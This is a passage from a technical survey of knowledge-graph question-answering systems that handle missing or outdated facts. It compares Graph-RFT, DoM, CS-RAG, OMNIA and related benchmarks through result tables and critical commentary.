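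m / (m + (1 − m)f)

With f = 0.2, this is 77% when 40% of the facts are missing, but only 36% when 10% are. On a nearly complete graph, it may therefore be better to search the graph again before trying another source.

### Planning and searching

Graph-RFT runs on Qwen2.5-7B. It writes a plan for the whole question before it searches, with each sub-question in the form of a search function. Other functions combine the results, for example by keeping only the answers that two lists share. One published example asks which team with a mascot named Rocky Nate Robinson plays for:

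1. The model plans to find the team with that mascot, find Robinson's teams, and keep any team on both lists.
2. It looks up Rocky's relations. A tool returns up to 15 that resemble "has mascot", and the model picks "team_mascot".
3. A second tool follows that relation and returns the Denver Nuggets.
4. The model picks the "teams" relation for Robinson, but the tool reports that the graph has nothing under it and suggests a search engine.
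5. The model searches the web, and a document lists six professional teams, including the Nuggets.
6. The Nuggets are the only team on both lists, so the model gives that answer.

The web search only confirmed the answer here, since step 3 had already narrowed the candidates to one. The choice in step 4 was also easy, because the tool's message made it nearly obvious. The model needs more judgement when the graph returns something that may not answer the question. If it reaches its step limit without an answer, it answers from memory, and it has no action for declining to answer.

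### What the training rewards

Training has two stages. In the first, Song and colleagues had a larger model, QwQ-32B, answer questions with the same tools, then fine-tuned the smaller model on 4,862 of the transcripts. They kept only transcripts with a correct answer and a plan that GPT-4 judged reasonable. QwQ-32B also had to have found the answer in the graph without using the web if the graph was complete, and on the web if it was incomplete. The examples therefore include no failed web searches, and no cases where an incomplete graph was enough to answer the question.

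The second stage is reinforcement learning with a method called GRPO. The model attempts each question eight times, and training strengthens the attempts that score above the average for that question. This works poorly if no attempt uses the tools properly, which is why the fine-tuning comes first. Four elements make up the score:

- The answer reward is the F1 between the model's answers and the reference answers. Any response in the correct format earns at least 0.1.
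- The graph reward pays when the results from the graph contain the correct answer.
- The web reward pays when the web results contain it.
- A penalty of 0.1 applies if the web results contain the answer although the graph was complete, or don't contain it when the graph was incomplete.

Taken literally, the published formula excludes the last three elements from the reward for most attempts. It uses the answer reward alone whenever that reward is above zero, and every correctly formatted response earns at least 0.1. Removing either retrieval reward lowered the scores slightly, however, so the code may combine the elements differently.

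The penalty also requires a label for whether the graph is complete. Song and colleagues have this label because they deleted the triples themselves, using the same protocol as Xu and colleagues. To label a natural gap, somebody would first have to discover that the fact was missing.

The training also gives the model no reason to hold back a doubtful answer. A wrong answer in the correct format receives a reward of 0.1, and "I don't know" would receive the same, so H is effectively zero.

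### Scores with and without the missing facts

Song and colleagues used CWQ, WebQSP, and 3,000 questions each from GrailQA (up to four hops) and SimpleQuestions (one hop). The table compares Graph-RFT's Hits@1 with that of GoG running on GPT-4.

| Questions | Graph-RFT, complete | Graph-RFT, 40% deleted | GoG, complete | GoG, 40% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWQ | 80.7 | 67.2 | 75.2 | 60.4 |
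| WebQSP | 90.6 | 86.3 | 84.4 | 80.3 |
| GrailQA | 84.6 | 73.3 | 76.8 | 69.4 |
| SimpleQuestions | 76.9 | 62.4 | 68.9 | 56.4 |

These are strong results for a seven-billion-parameter model, although Graph-RFT had special training and GoG had none. A second version, built on the instruction-tuned Qwen model, scored 1.5 to 3.7 points lower. Paths-over-Graph (a GPT-4 system also abbreviated PoG, like Plan-on-Graph) beat Graph-RFT on WebQSP and SimpleQuestions when the graph was complete, but trailed it on all four sets at 40% deletion. Song and colleagues' plots also show Graph-RFT ahead of GoG on CWQ and WebQSP at 20% and 60% deletion.

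When facts were missing, Graph-RFT's score fell about as much as GoG's on CWQ (13.5 points against 14.8) and WebQSP (4.3 against 4.1), and more on GrailQA (11.3 against 7.4) and SimpleQuestions (14.5 against 12.5). The Graph-RFT paper nevertheless describes the method as stable under these conditions. The drops were roughly similar even though Graph-RFT could search the web and GoG could only fall back on GPT-4's memory. Graph-RFT uses a smaller model that knows less than GPT-4, and web search may have made up for that difference.

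SimpleQuestions shows the effect of missing facts most clearly, because each question depends on one fact. At 40% deletion, about 60% of the questions keep that fact. If Graph-RFT still answers 76.9% of those correctly, it must answer about 41% of the others correctly to reach its overall score of 62.4%. The 41% estimate is probably a little high, since some questions have several answers. Even with web search, Graph-RFT seems to have failed on most questions whose fact was missing.

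### The decision or the second source?

Song and colleagues removed planning and web search in turn, at 40% deletion.

| Version | CWQ | WebQSP | GrailQA | SimpleQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph search only | 49.4 | 69.7 | 58.9 | 53.8 |
| Graph and web search | 55.3 | 74.2 | 63.5 | 61.7 |
| Graph search and planning | 62.6 | 83.4 | 69.1 | 57.3 |
| All three | 67.2 | 86.3 | 73.3 | 62.4 |

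Adding web search to the version that plans raises scores by 3 to 5 points. Adding planning to the version with web search raises them by 10 to 12 points on the three datasets with longer questions, but by less than one point on SimpleQuestions, where there is little to plan. Most of Graph-RFT's lead over GoG therefore has little to do with missing facts, which is consistent with its lead of 5.5 to 8 points even when the graph is complete.

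The 3 to 5 point gain reflects both having a second source and knowing when to use it. Removing the web reward lowered scores by 0.9 to 2.8 points, and removing the graph reward lowered them by 0.8 to 3.6. These small losses suggest that the learned timing matters less than access to the web. Skipping the initial fine-tuning lowered scores by 21 points on CWQ and 8 on SimpleQuestions, but that stage teaches planning and tool use as well as timing. A natural comparison would be a fixed rule, such as searching the web whenever the graph returns nothing. If that rule scored as well, the model would have gained little from learning when to search.

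Graph-RFT searches the web more often as the graph loses facts, and more often on CWQ than on WebQSP. Song and colleagues treat a 20% search rate as ideal at 20% deletion. That would suit one-hop questions, but by the earlier estimate, this level of deletion breaks about 32% of CWQ paths. If the search rate is the share of questions that trigger a search, 20% is too low for CWQ.

The researchers also examined samples of 50 failures. The most common failure was a wrong answer after a sound series of steps. This happened more on incomplete graphs, partly because web documents use different names from Freebase. With the complete graph, the model mainly struggled to choose the right relation. When that relation was missing, it often failed to judge whether the entities it had found were enough to answer the question, a judgement that the training should improve. Faulty plans were more common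 on CWQ, and calls to tools that don't exist were rare.

### Declining the whole question

TGComplete can decline a single fact and still answer the question. Patidar, Faldu and colleagues (2022), in *Do I have the Knowledge to Answer?*, tested whether systems decline the question itself when the graph can't answer it. They started from GrailQA and deleted entity types, relations, entities and facts from Freebase. A question with several answers became unanswerable only when the deletions broke the path to every answer. The resulting dataset, GrailQAbility, has 50,507 questions, a third of them unanswerable.

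The set has two kinds of unanswerable question. If the graph lacks only Cupertino's time zone, a system can still write the right query and should return it, even though running it returns nothing. If the graph has no "timezone" relation, no valid query exists, and the system should report that it can't write one.

The next table shows how often five systems answered the unanswerable questions. I is each system's score when trained only on answerable questions, and II is its score after researchers added unanswerable questions to the training and set a confidence level below which the system declines to answer. The results for Pangu and RetinaQA come from *RetinaQA* (Faldu, Bhattacharya and Mausam, 2024).

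| System | Answered anyway, I | Answered anyway, II | F1 on answerable questions, I | F1 on answerable questions, II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RnG-KBQA | 60% | 10% | 78.1 | 70.8 |
| ReTraCk | 33% | 15% | 66.9 | 61.1 |
| TIARA | 41% | 9% | 82.8 | 76.0 |
| Pangu | 78% | 20% | 78.7 | 75.2 |
| RetinaQA | 37% | 8% | 81.2 | 77.9 |

Without the changes, the systems answered between a third and more than three quarters of the unanswerable questions. Judging by how much the scores rise when the original answers count as correct, only about 10% to 20% of these responses were right. The systems often substituted a similar relation for the missing one. One question, which originally had seven answers, asks which football leagues share a league system with the Highland Football League. After the deletion, a system looked for leagues that play the same sport and returned 152, only one of which was among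 the original seven.

The changes made every system better at declining unanswerable questions but worse at answering the others, so whether they help overall depends on how many questions are unanswerable. TIARA gained 32.3 points on unanswerable questions and lost 6.8 on the others. If a correct refusal counts as much as a correct answer, TIARA improves overall when more than about 17% of questions are unanswerable. For RetinaQA, the threshold is about 10%.

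Some correct refusals were made for the wrong reason. When only a fact was missing, the adapted ReTraCk declined 76% of the time but produced the right query for only 11% of the questions. The right query identifies the missing fact, which a system like Graph-RFT could then look up on the web. RetinaQA produced the right query for 76% of these questions. It can build a query from the graph's list of relations without following a path through the graph, so it can do this even when a fact is missing.

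Later work with GPT-4 needed far fewer training examples. *Iterative Repair with Weak Verifiers for Few-shot Transfer in KBQA with Unanswerability* (Sawhney, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) had the model translate each query back into English and check whether it still matched the original question. The method also treated an empty result as a warning sign instead of proof of a mistake. On GrailQAbility, these and other checks left the refusal rate at about 80% but raised the share of unanswerable questions with the right diagnosis from 37% to 59%. In a test on 100 questions, replacing the method's more cautious vote with a plain majority vote raised F1 on answerable questions from 57 to 63 but cut correct refusals from 90% to 64%.

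Language models that read triples directly also tend to answer too often. In *KG-Guard*, Sawczyn, Bielak and Kajdanowicz (2026) gave a model part of the graph for each question and let it answer "unknown". On the CWQ test questions, 22% of its responses were correct, 55% were wrong and 23% were refusals, counting each entity it named as a separate response. The researchers then trained a small graph network to flag wrong answers. When they sent the flagged answers back to the model for another attempt, F1 rose by 13 to 14.5 points.

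Access to a search tool may make models slightly less likely to decline unanswerable questions. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested nine models on 1,188 general questions, half of them unanswerable, such as how many eggs tigers lay. Search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered correct refusals on the unanswerable ones from about 54% to 48%. One small model, Hermes3-3B, accounts for more than half of that fall, and the other eight lost about 2.5 points on average. Search also doubled the cost per correct response, which is the total cost of tokens and searches divided by the number of correct answers and refusals.

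### When the search starts in the wrong place

A system can also fail on a complete graph if it can't find where to start. Most of the tests so far supply the topic entity, but a user may ask where "Romney" went to university when the graph lists "Mitt Romney" among many similar names. *Towards Open-World Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Knowledge Graph* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026; not the Xu of GoG) introduces AnchorRAG, which extracts names from the question, corrects their spelling and finds entities with similar names. It ranks entities higher if their relations fit the question, then searches from the top three in parallel. With GPT-4o-mini, it scored 63.4 on GrailQA, compared with 48.7 for ToG when ToG also had to find its own starting point. Without the check on relations, AnchorRAG fell to 42.8. That loss of more than 20 points, with every fact still in the graph, is larger than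 the 11 points Graph-RFT lost on GrailQA when 40% of the needed triples were missing.

Starting a graph search from the wrong entity can be worse than not using the graph. On WebQSP with the Qwen-Plus model, Plan-on-Graph scored 33.1 when it had to find the topic entity itself, while the model alone scored 63.3. AnchorRAG scored 73.3, but the savings reported for a version that uses fewer tokens imply that the full system uses more than twice as many as ToG. In a harder test on GrailQA with misspelled names, AnchorRAG's score fell from 62.7 to 55.4 and ToG's from 41.9 to 32.1. The misspellings account for only part of the drop, because about one in eleven questions in that test came from other datasets and had no answer that could be retrieved directly from the graph.

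## Questions about recent facts, where memory fails too

Deleting a fact such as Cupertino's time zone from a copy of Freebase does not remove it from language models' training data. Freebase stopped taking new facts years ago, and its contents have long been on the web. Deletion tests therefore favour systems that answer from memory when the graph lacks a fact. BRINK avoids this by replacing names with random numbers. Tests can also avoid it by asking about facts that are newer than the graph and, ideally, newer than the model's training.

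New facts can also make existing triples outdated, which deleting triples does not. If Apple moved its headquarters to Austin this year, last year's graph would still list Cupertino, and a model whose training ended last year would give the same wrong answer. GoG generates a triple and TGComplete looks for text only when the graph lacks an answer, so neither would correct the error, and an outdated triple can therefore do more harm than a missing one.

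### How much the training date matters

In *How Much Reasoning Do Retrieval-Augmented Models Add beyond LLMs?*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked three Qwen models film and sports questions from March 2024, without retrieval. The table shows each model's accuracy in per cent and its knowledge cutoff date.

| Questions | Qwen2-72B (June 2023) | Qwen2.5-72B (October 2023) | Qwen3-32B (mid-2024) |
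|---|---|---|---|
| Film, all | 24.4 | 34.3 | 43.9 |
| Sport, all | 16.2 | 23.8 | 32.7 |
| Film, fast-changing facts | 5.4 | 15.6 | 22.3 |
| Sport, fast-changing facts | 3.8 | 11.6 | 27.4 |

When asked for Denis Villeneuve's latest film, the two older models gave *Dune* (2021), which had once been right, and the newest gave *Dune: Part Two* (2024).

Lin and colleagues argue that general improvement can't explain such gains, because the models' ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, rose by only 6.7%. But the rating scale has no natural zero, so that percentage means little. The ratings rose by 84 points, which implies that people would prefer the newest model to the oldest about 62% of the time, a sizeable improvement. The results on fast-changing facts are better evidence for their argument, since accuracy on sport doubled across all questions but rose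 sevenfold on those about fast-changing facts.

WebQSP and CWQ date from 2016 and 2018, so exposure to them in training may also partly explain why scores without a graph rise from one model to the next.

### Questions about what Freebase lacks

*Debate over Mixed-knowledge* (Liu, Shao and colleagues, 2025; a different Liu from those behind JCQL and CCoR) introduces Incomplete Knowledge Graph WebQuestions (IKGWQ), a question set built from real gaps in Freebase. The researchers took topic entities from CWQ and WebQSP, fetched the current Wikipedia text about each one, and had a language model write questions and answers from it, concentrating on facts that Freebase lacks. People then filtered, reworded and checked the results.

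The set has only 200 questions. In 162 of them, the graph has the entities but lacks a needed relation between them. In the other 38, an entity is missing, a case the deletion tests don't cover. Nearly half of the questions need three hops, and some need five.

One question is which of Armie Hammer's films is in the National Film Registry, a list of American films chosen for preservation. The answer is *The Social Network*, which the Library of Congress (2024) added in December 2024, long after Freebase closed. A model could still guess this, because *The Social Network* is the most acclaimed of Hammer's older films. Films must be at least ten years old to qualify, which rules out *Call Me by Your Name* (2017).

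Liu and colleagues set out to cover facts that are missing or outdated in Freebase, but they classify every question as involving either a missing entity or a missing relation. Their question set therefore doesn't show how often systems repeat an outdated fact that is still in the graph, as in the Austin example.

### A graph agent, a text agent and a judge

The paper's system, Debate over Mixed-knowledge (DoM), consults the graph and Wikipedia for every part of a question, whether or not the graph seems to have a gap. It works like this:

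1. A language model splits the question into sub-questions.
2. A graph agent links the current entity to Freebase and explores from there for up to three steps, following relations in both directions.
3. A text agent fetches Wikipedia articles about the same entity, cuts them into pieces of 500 tokens, and reads the three most relevant.
4. A judge compares the two answers and the reasoning behind them, settles on one answer, and rewrites the next sub-question to fit it.
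5. After at most six rounds, the model writes a final answer from the record of all the rounds.

For the Hammer question, the graph agent finds *The Social Network* in the first round, and the text agent finds nothing useful. In the second round, the graph agent can't continue because no triple connects the film to the registry, but the text agent finds a passage that links them. The judge combines the two findings and gives the right answer.

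The agents never contradict each other here, because each contributes nothing in one of the rounds. The procedure is also only loosely a debate, since the agents report to the judge and don't answer each other's arguments. A real conflict would be harder to resolve. If the answer were Cupertino in the graph but Austin in a recent article, the judge would need to determine which source was newer, and the published method has no explicit rule for comparing dates.

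Both agents can also fall back on memory. The graph agent does so if it runs out of steps or can't find the entity in Freebase, and the text agent does so if its passages are inadequate. Because both run on the same language model, their answers from memory will often match. If both fall back on the same question, the judge may mistake matching outdated answers for independent confirmation.

### Large gains on new questions, small ones on old

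These are Hits@1 scores with DeepSeek-V3 as the backbone. The CWQ and WebQSP columns use graphs with 40% of the crucial triples deleted, except in the first two rows, which use no graph.

| System | IKGWQ | CWQ | WebQSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No graph, plain prompt | 28.5 | 50.1 | 68.8 |
| No graph, step-by-step prompt | 51.0 | 54.3 | 66.3 |
| ToG | 46.5 | 52.0 | 70.2 |
| Paths-over-Graph | 27.5 | 55.9 | 78.0 |
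| GoG | 49.5 | 60.4 | 78.1 |
| DoM | 84.5 | 62.0 | 81.7 |

On IKGWQ, none of the three systems that rely on the graph and the model's memory beat the step-by-step prompt. ToG and GoG came within the margin of error, which is about seven points either way for 200 questions, but Paths-over-Graph scored little more than half as much as the prompt. In a smaller test with GPT-4o on 100 questions, GoG scored 45 and the model alone scored 58. Liu and colleagues suggest that the triples GoG retrieves on IKGWQ are often too remote from the missing fact to help fill the gap, and that such triples can mislead the model.

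DoM beat GoG by 35 points on IKGWQ but by only 1.6 on CWQ and 3.6 on WebQSP. Much of the lead on IKGWQ arises because the answers come from Wikipedia articles about the topic entities, which DoM's text agent reads. GoG, ToG and Paths-over-Graph had no access to such articles. The result shows that a system can find new facts when it has the right source, but it isn't a fair comparison of ways to handle an incomplete graph.

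The ablation is a fairer test. On IKGWQ, DoM with only its graph agent scored about as well as the language model alone and better than GoG. Liu and colleagues attribute its lead over GoG to the fact that the agent answers a sub-question from memory when its search fails. On both IKGWQ and CWQ, the two agents together did better than either one alone, so the graph helped even on questions it couldn't fully answer. On the Hammer question, for example, the graph supplied the film, which the text agent used to guide its search.

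Wikipedia helped less in restoring deleted Freebase facts. On CWQ, DoM's score fell from 73.3 with the complete graph to 62.0 at 40% deletion, even with the Wikipedia text. This fits Kang and colleagues' finding that few of the correct facts added to such graphs have a supporting passage in their Wikipedia collection.

The second agent and the judge add little to token use or running time. For 100 CWQ questions, DoM used about 712,000 tokens and took 61 minutes, compared with 645,000 tokens and 52 minutes for GoG. Paths-over-Graph took nearly four hours.

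### Memory fails less than expected

DeepSeek-V3 answered about half of the IKGWQ questions with no graph and no text, almost as large a share as on CWQ. Step-by-step prompting raised its score from 28.5 to 51.0 without adding information, so the model must already have stored, or been able to guess, much of what it needed.

Results for other models point the same way.

| Backbone | IKGWQ, no graph | IKGWQ, DoM | CWQ, no graph | CWQ, DoM at 40% deletion |
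|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 51.0 | 84.5 | 54.3 | 62.0 |
| Qwen-Max | 52.5 | 78.0 | 51.2 | 59.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 35.5 | 69.0 | 47.7 | 54.9 |

Without a graph, only Qwen2.5-72B did clearly worse on IKGWQ than on CWQ. Its knowledge ends in October 2023, whereas the tested version of Qwen-Max dates from January 2025, so recency may explain some of the difference between the two models.

With no graph or text, the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 answered 41% of 100 IKGWQ questions correctly, compared with 51% on CWQ. Its training data end in September 2021, so many of the IKGWQ questions must either concern older facts that Freebase never recorded or have answers that a model can guess from older knowledge. IKGWQ is therefore a good test of real gaps in a graph, but only partly a test of facts that are new to the model. Sorting the questions by the date when each answer became true would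 separate the older facts from the new ones.

On IKGWQ, GPT-4o did worse than DeepSeek-V3 within both GoG and DoM, although it did better on its own. Liu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's more independent reasoning fits badly into a fixed sequence of steps. The gaps are two and three points on 100 questions, so they may be due to chance.

### From 84.5% to 14.5%

Kang and colleagues ran the same 200 questions with Qwen2.5-7B and got very different results. GoG answered 27 correctly (13.5%), and TGComplete, which adds a fact only if it judges that a passage supports it, answered 29 (14.5%). The difference is far too small to show that either system is better (p = 0.845).

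GoG's scores in the two studies help explain the 70-point gap between DoM and TGComplete. GoG reads no outside text in either study, but it scored 49.5 with DeepSeek-V3 and 13.5 with the small Qwen model. This 36-point difference must come from the backbone, the scoring or other details of the set-up. DoM scored 35 points higher than GoG with the same backbone, DeepSeek-V3, and the same scoring, so that lead comes from the text and how DoM uses it.

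The backbone probably explains most of the first part. Qwen2.5-7B has about a tenth as many parameters as Qwen2.5-72B, which scored 15.5 points below DeepSeek-V3 both with DoM and without a graph. A weak model can make a mistake at each step of a three-hop question. GoG lost less from the same change of backbone on CWQ at 40% deletion, where it fell from 60.4 to 39.3. Perhaps this is because a small model is less likely to know the facts that IKGWQ requires.

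Scoring may contribute too. Both papers report exact-match scores, but one may count matches more strictly than the other. Scoring both sets of saved answers with the same program would show how much this matters.

TGComplete also had some access to Wikipedia, but scored only a point higher than GoG. Because it turns to live Wikipedia only when its fixed collection has nothing on an entity, an older article in the collection could keep it from retrieving the current one. It also uses text only to fill gaps, whereas DoM's text agent tries to answer every sub-question directly. If the small model makes a mistake before reaching the gap, TGComplete will look up the wrong fact.

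Under the stricter check by another model, 12.5% of the facts TGComplete added had clear support in a passage, compared with 3.7% for GoG. However, only 18 of TGComplete's facts had any supporting passage, so the 12.5% is based on very few cases. Kang and colleagues attribute the low rate to searching summaries of entities, which often don't include recent developments.

### Questions from new research papers

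HybridRAG-Bench, the main contribution of the paper by Lin and colleagues, tries to make sure that the facts are newer than the models. It is a program for producing fresh question sets, so researchers can repeat the process when the next models arrive. The steps are:

1. Choose a subject and a range of dates, and collect the research papers posted to the arXiv archive in that period.
2. Have a language model extract a knowledge graph from the papers, keeping a link from each fact to the text it came from.
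3. Pick a path through the graph and gather the passages that support each step.
4. Have a language model write a question and answer from the path and passages, or skip the path if the evidence is too thin.
5. Remove questions that the evidence doesn't answer, and those that only make sense next to the paper, such as questions about "Theorem 12".

Lin and colleagues made 2,869 questions about reinforcement learning, technology policy and bioinformatics. Some need one fact, some need several, some are open-ended, and some are counterfactual, asking what would change if, for example, a study had used another method. Three people checked 300 of the questions and judged 96% of them answerable and 92% of the answers correct.

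The next table gives accuracy for three of the seven models, averaged here over the three subjects. A language model did the marking.

| Method | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval, plain prompt | 40.4 | 25.9 | 24.1 |
| No retrieval, step by step | 38.6 | 36.9 | 28.7 |
| Neighbouring graph facts only | 32.6 | 23.2 | 25.0 |
| ToG (graph search) | 41.4 | 42.2 | 16.4 |
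| Text search | 44.7 | 47.9 | 39.2 |
| Text search and neighbouring facts | 51.9 | 51.8 | 45.8 |
| Think-on-Graph 2.0 (graph and text) | 64.8 | 59.3 | 50.9 |
| EvoReasoner (graph and text) | 73.6 | 70.5 | 56.4 |

Models without retrieval still answered a quarter to two fifths of the questions correctly, which seems too many if the facts are new. Overlap with training data is probably not the main reason. Qwen3-VL's knowledge runs to the middle or end of 2025, about two years later than Qwen2.5-72B's, but with step-by-step prompts it scored only about one point higher in each subject. In the film and sports question set, by contrast, a knowledge cutoff about a year later had doubled the sports scores.

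Much of the no-retrieval score comes from the counterfactual questions. On the policy papers, Qwen2.5-72B got 92% of these right with no evidence, but only 27% of the one-fact questions. A cautious, sensible answer seems to be enough to get a counterfactual question right. Without these questions, DeepSeek-V3.2's plain-prompt score on the policy papers would fall from 44% to 34%. New papers discuss a lot of older work, so a model can answer some of the remaining questions without having seen the paper.

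The counterfactual questions also distort the comparison between methods. With text search, DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy on the policy papers fell slightly, from 44% to 42%. It fell from 86% to 12% on the counterfactual questions but rose from 34% to 48% on all the others. Lin and colleagues say that adding an entity's neighbouring graph facts to the prompt can do harm because most of them are irrelevant. But their own inspection found that the model often answered "I don't know" to counterfactual questions when it had only those facts. When these questions are excluded, the neighbouring facts made little difference to DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy on the policy papers (36% with them, 34% without).

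Among multi-hop questions, graph search using ToG with Qwen2.5-72B beat text search only on the harder ones, whose paths run through entities with very many links. On bioinformatics papers, it answered 45% of these, compared with 22% for text search. Text search was slightly ahead on ordinary multi-hop questions in all three subjects, and far ahead on open-ended questions. These results only partly support Lin and colleagues' claim that graph methods consistently beat text search on multi-hop questions.

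Small models again searched the graph badly. ToG lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 24% to 16%, much as it had hurt Qwen2.5-7B on WebQSP. With GPT-5 Nano, ToG scored between 8% and 11%, at most about half the model's score with a plain prompt.

Think-on-Graph 2.0, which alternates between the graph and the text, gained far more than either ToG or text search. EvoReasoner did too, and it had the highest average for all three models in the table. Several of the people who built the benchmark also created EvoReasoner and the program that extracted the graphs, so EvoReasoner may suit these graphs unusually well. Think-on-Graph 2.0 comes from a different group, so its lead of 11 to 20 points over text search is stronger evidence that combining the two sources helps.

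## Graphs extracted from documents, where facts are lost before any question is asked

The graph in HybridRAG-Bench consists of triples that a language model extracted from research papers. An organisation can build a graph from its own documents in the same way, but the model will miss some facts and distort others. When a fact is missing from such a graph, the text that states it is still available, unlike when a fact is missing from Freebase. A system can go back to that text, provided it detects that the graph has failed.

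### From sentences to triples

Nishida, Munne and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting GraphRAG*, divide extraction into three steps:

1. Find the names in the text and give each one a type, such as "chemical" or "disease".
2. Link each name to an entry in a reference list, so that two names for the same thing become one entity.
3. Decide which entities the text connects, and by which relation.

Ieng, Sahri and colleagues (2026), in *OMNIA*, show how a fact can get lost along the way. GPT-4 extracted a graph from a collection of statements about COVID-19, which included these three (shortened here):

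- Remdesivir and chloroquine inhibit 2019-nCoV, an early name for the virus, in the laboratory.
- The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved the emergency use of chloroquine phosphate to treat COVID-19.
- Patients with severe COVID-19 are recovering at a Chicago hospital that treats them with remdesivir.

GPT-4 turned the statements about remdesivir and chloroquine into (remdesivir, inhibits, 2019-ncov), (chloroquine, inhibits, 2019-ncov) and (remdesivir, treats, sars-cov-2). It left out (chloroquine, treats, sars-cov-2), which Ieng and colleagues derive from the second statement. If a user asks which drugs doctors have used against the virus, a search of these triples finds only remdesivir. The virus also appears under two names, so a search that starts from "2019-ncov" finds no treatment.

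Even the missing triple would have left out that the approval was an emergency measure, which the original sentence makes clear. "Treats" reads like an established fact, but the FDA withdrew the emergency approval in June 2020 because it had concluded that the drug was unlikely to work.

Nishida and colleagues measured such losses on documents that people had annotated with triples. In medical abstracts, where the only relation was that a chemical induces a disease, GPT-4o-mini found 90% of the annotated triples, but only 38% of the triples it extracted were in the annotations. In Wikipedia articles, which involve many types of relation, it found 19% of the annotated triples, and 11% of those it extracted matched the annotations. Some of the mismatches may be true facts, because the model could invent its own relation names and the annotators may have missed some facts.

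The poor extraction did less damage to the answers than you might expect from these figures. In the default set-up for the Wikipedia questions, replacing the hand-made triples with ones extracted by GPT-4o-mini reduced the share of needed triples retrieved from 45.1% to 5.6%, but the share of correct answers found fell only from 18.3% to 14.5%. GPT-4o, which wrote the answers, must have known many of them already or read them from triples that the annotations don't include. On the medical questions, the same replacement reduced the share of answers found by the best set-up from 56.7% to 28.0%.

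Small models trained to extract triples did much better than GPT-4o-mini. With their triples, the system found 18.2% of the answers to the Wikipedia questions, almost as many as with the hand-made triples. But the models were trained on documents from the same collections as the questions, so they would probably do worse on an organisation's own documents.

### How bad triples mislead a search

Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared five language models as graph builders in *Toward Robust GraphRAG*, the revised version of *Don't Worry About Quality*. ("GraphRAG" is the usual name for systems that retrieve material through a graph.) They took 300 questions from three sets based on Wikipedia and checked what each model extracted from the sentences that support the answers. The best model produced correct triples for only 68% of these sentences. If errors are independent, it would correctly extract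 all the supporting sentences for 46% of questions that need two and 31% of questions that need three.

Some of the errors are spurious triples. A model may read a sentence about Jeremy Renner's nomination for an Academy Award and write that Renner is "associated with" the award, and a search for winners could then return him. It may also read that Karl Marx was born in Trier and studied in Bonn and write (Trier, related to, Bonn), a link the sentence doesn't state. Ma and colleagues call the result retrieval drift, because the search follows plausible links away from the right path.

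Other errors leave something out. One example graph records that the iPhone 13 uses the A15 Bionic chip and that Apple has its headquarters in Cupertino, but not that Apple designed the chip. A search for the city where the chip's designer is based reaches the A15 but has no correct link to follow. Many systems then follow whatever link looks closest, which Ma and colleagues call retrieval hallucination. A model can also drop a detail such as a date, so "founded SpaceX in 2002" becomes "founded SpaceX".

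### Checking the graph before relying on it

Ma and colleagues leave the graph as it is and try to detect when it can't support the next step. Their system, CS-RAG, would handle the chip question like this:

1. GPT-4o-mini writes a plan with blanks: (iPhone 13, powered by, ?chip), (?chip, designed by, ?company), (?company, headquartered in, ?city). It also lists other wordings for each relation.
2. Starting from the known entity, the system collects its links and keeps those whose relations are closest to the planned wordings. A ranking model scores them, and the system converts the scores into probabilities p that add up to 1.
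3. It calculates the effective number of candidates, N = 1/Σp².
4. If N is at or below a threshold, the system fills the blank and continues. Otherwise, it searches the source passages for that step.

Two candidates with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give N = 1.2, and two equal ones give N = 2. The thresholds ranged from 1.5 to 2.0, depending on the question set. At 1.5, the leading candidate must have a probability of at least 2/3.

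This check shows whether one candidate stands out, not whether it is right. If the A15 has only one link left, that link gets a probability of 1 and passes, even if it is irrelevant. False passes can't be very common, though, because 82% to 95% of the steps that passed led to the right entity. A question with several correct answers can also wrongly fail the check.

The next table compares F1 on two of the question sets when a very small model (Qwen-3-1.7B) extracts the graph and when a much better extractor (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) does.

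| System | MuSiQue, Qwen graph | MuSiQue, Gemini graph | HotpotQA, Qwen graph | HotpotQA, Gemini graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HippoRAG2 | 17.6 | 43.1 | 22.8 | 66.2 |
| GFM-RAG | 17.4 | 38.7 | 28.5 | 70.4 |
| NeuroPath | 22.8 | 44.4 | 34.2 | 66.2 |
| CS-RAG | 41.9 | 45.6 | 66.4 | 70.6 |

CS-RAG's very large advantage with the bad graph almost disappears with the good one. On the third dataset, 2WikiMultihopQA, GFM-RAG beat CS-RAG 74.0 to 71.6 with Gemini's graph.

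When the graph is bad, CS-RAG mostly uses the text instead. With Qwen's graph, only 14% to 18% of steps passed the check, and CS-RAG used the text for the rest. Relying on text more often also improved accuracy when the graph was fairly good. On HotpotQA with GPT-4o-mini's graph, F1 rose from 62.4 to 72.1 when a stricter threshold reduced the share of steps that passed from 83% to 20%. The pattern was the same on MuSiQue, but results were best on 2WikiMultihopQA with a threshold between these two.

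On HotpotQA and MuSiQue, the graph's main benefit may be that it reduces the time and text needed to answer a question. The stricter HotpotQA setting took 3.2 seconds per question instead of 1.7 and gave the answering model 2,000 tokens of evidence instead of 800. Since N is never below 1, setting the threshold under 1 would send every step to the text, which would test whether the graph improves accuracy at all. CS-RAG also fails when the passages don't state the missing link clearly.

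### Filling the gaps in advance

OMNIA, the system from Ieng and colleagues, tries to restore missing triples before anyone asks a question. It groups entities that share a relation and a tail, such as remdesivir and chloroquine, which both have the link "inhibits 2019-ncov". It then gives every member of the group the other members' links. Remdesivir also has the link "treats sars-cov-2", so OMNIA proposes the same link for chloroquine, which restores the missing triple.

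The same step also produces many false triples, so two filters follow. TransE, a link-prediction model, discards a triple if the sum of its head and relation vectors is too far from its tail vector. A language model, Mistral-7B, then evaluates the remaining triples. In the best-performing versions, its context includes similar triples from the graph.

Ieng and colleagues tested OMNIA by deleting a random 20% of the triples from each graph. The table shows how many of the deleted triples OMNIA proposed and how many were left after the TransE filter.

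| Graph | Deleted | Proposed | Left after TransE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoDEx-M, from Wikidata | 11,997 | 8,476 (71%) | 5,024 (42%) |
| FB15k-237, from Freebase | 11,854 | 5,818 (49%) | 3,836 (32%) |
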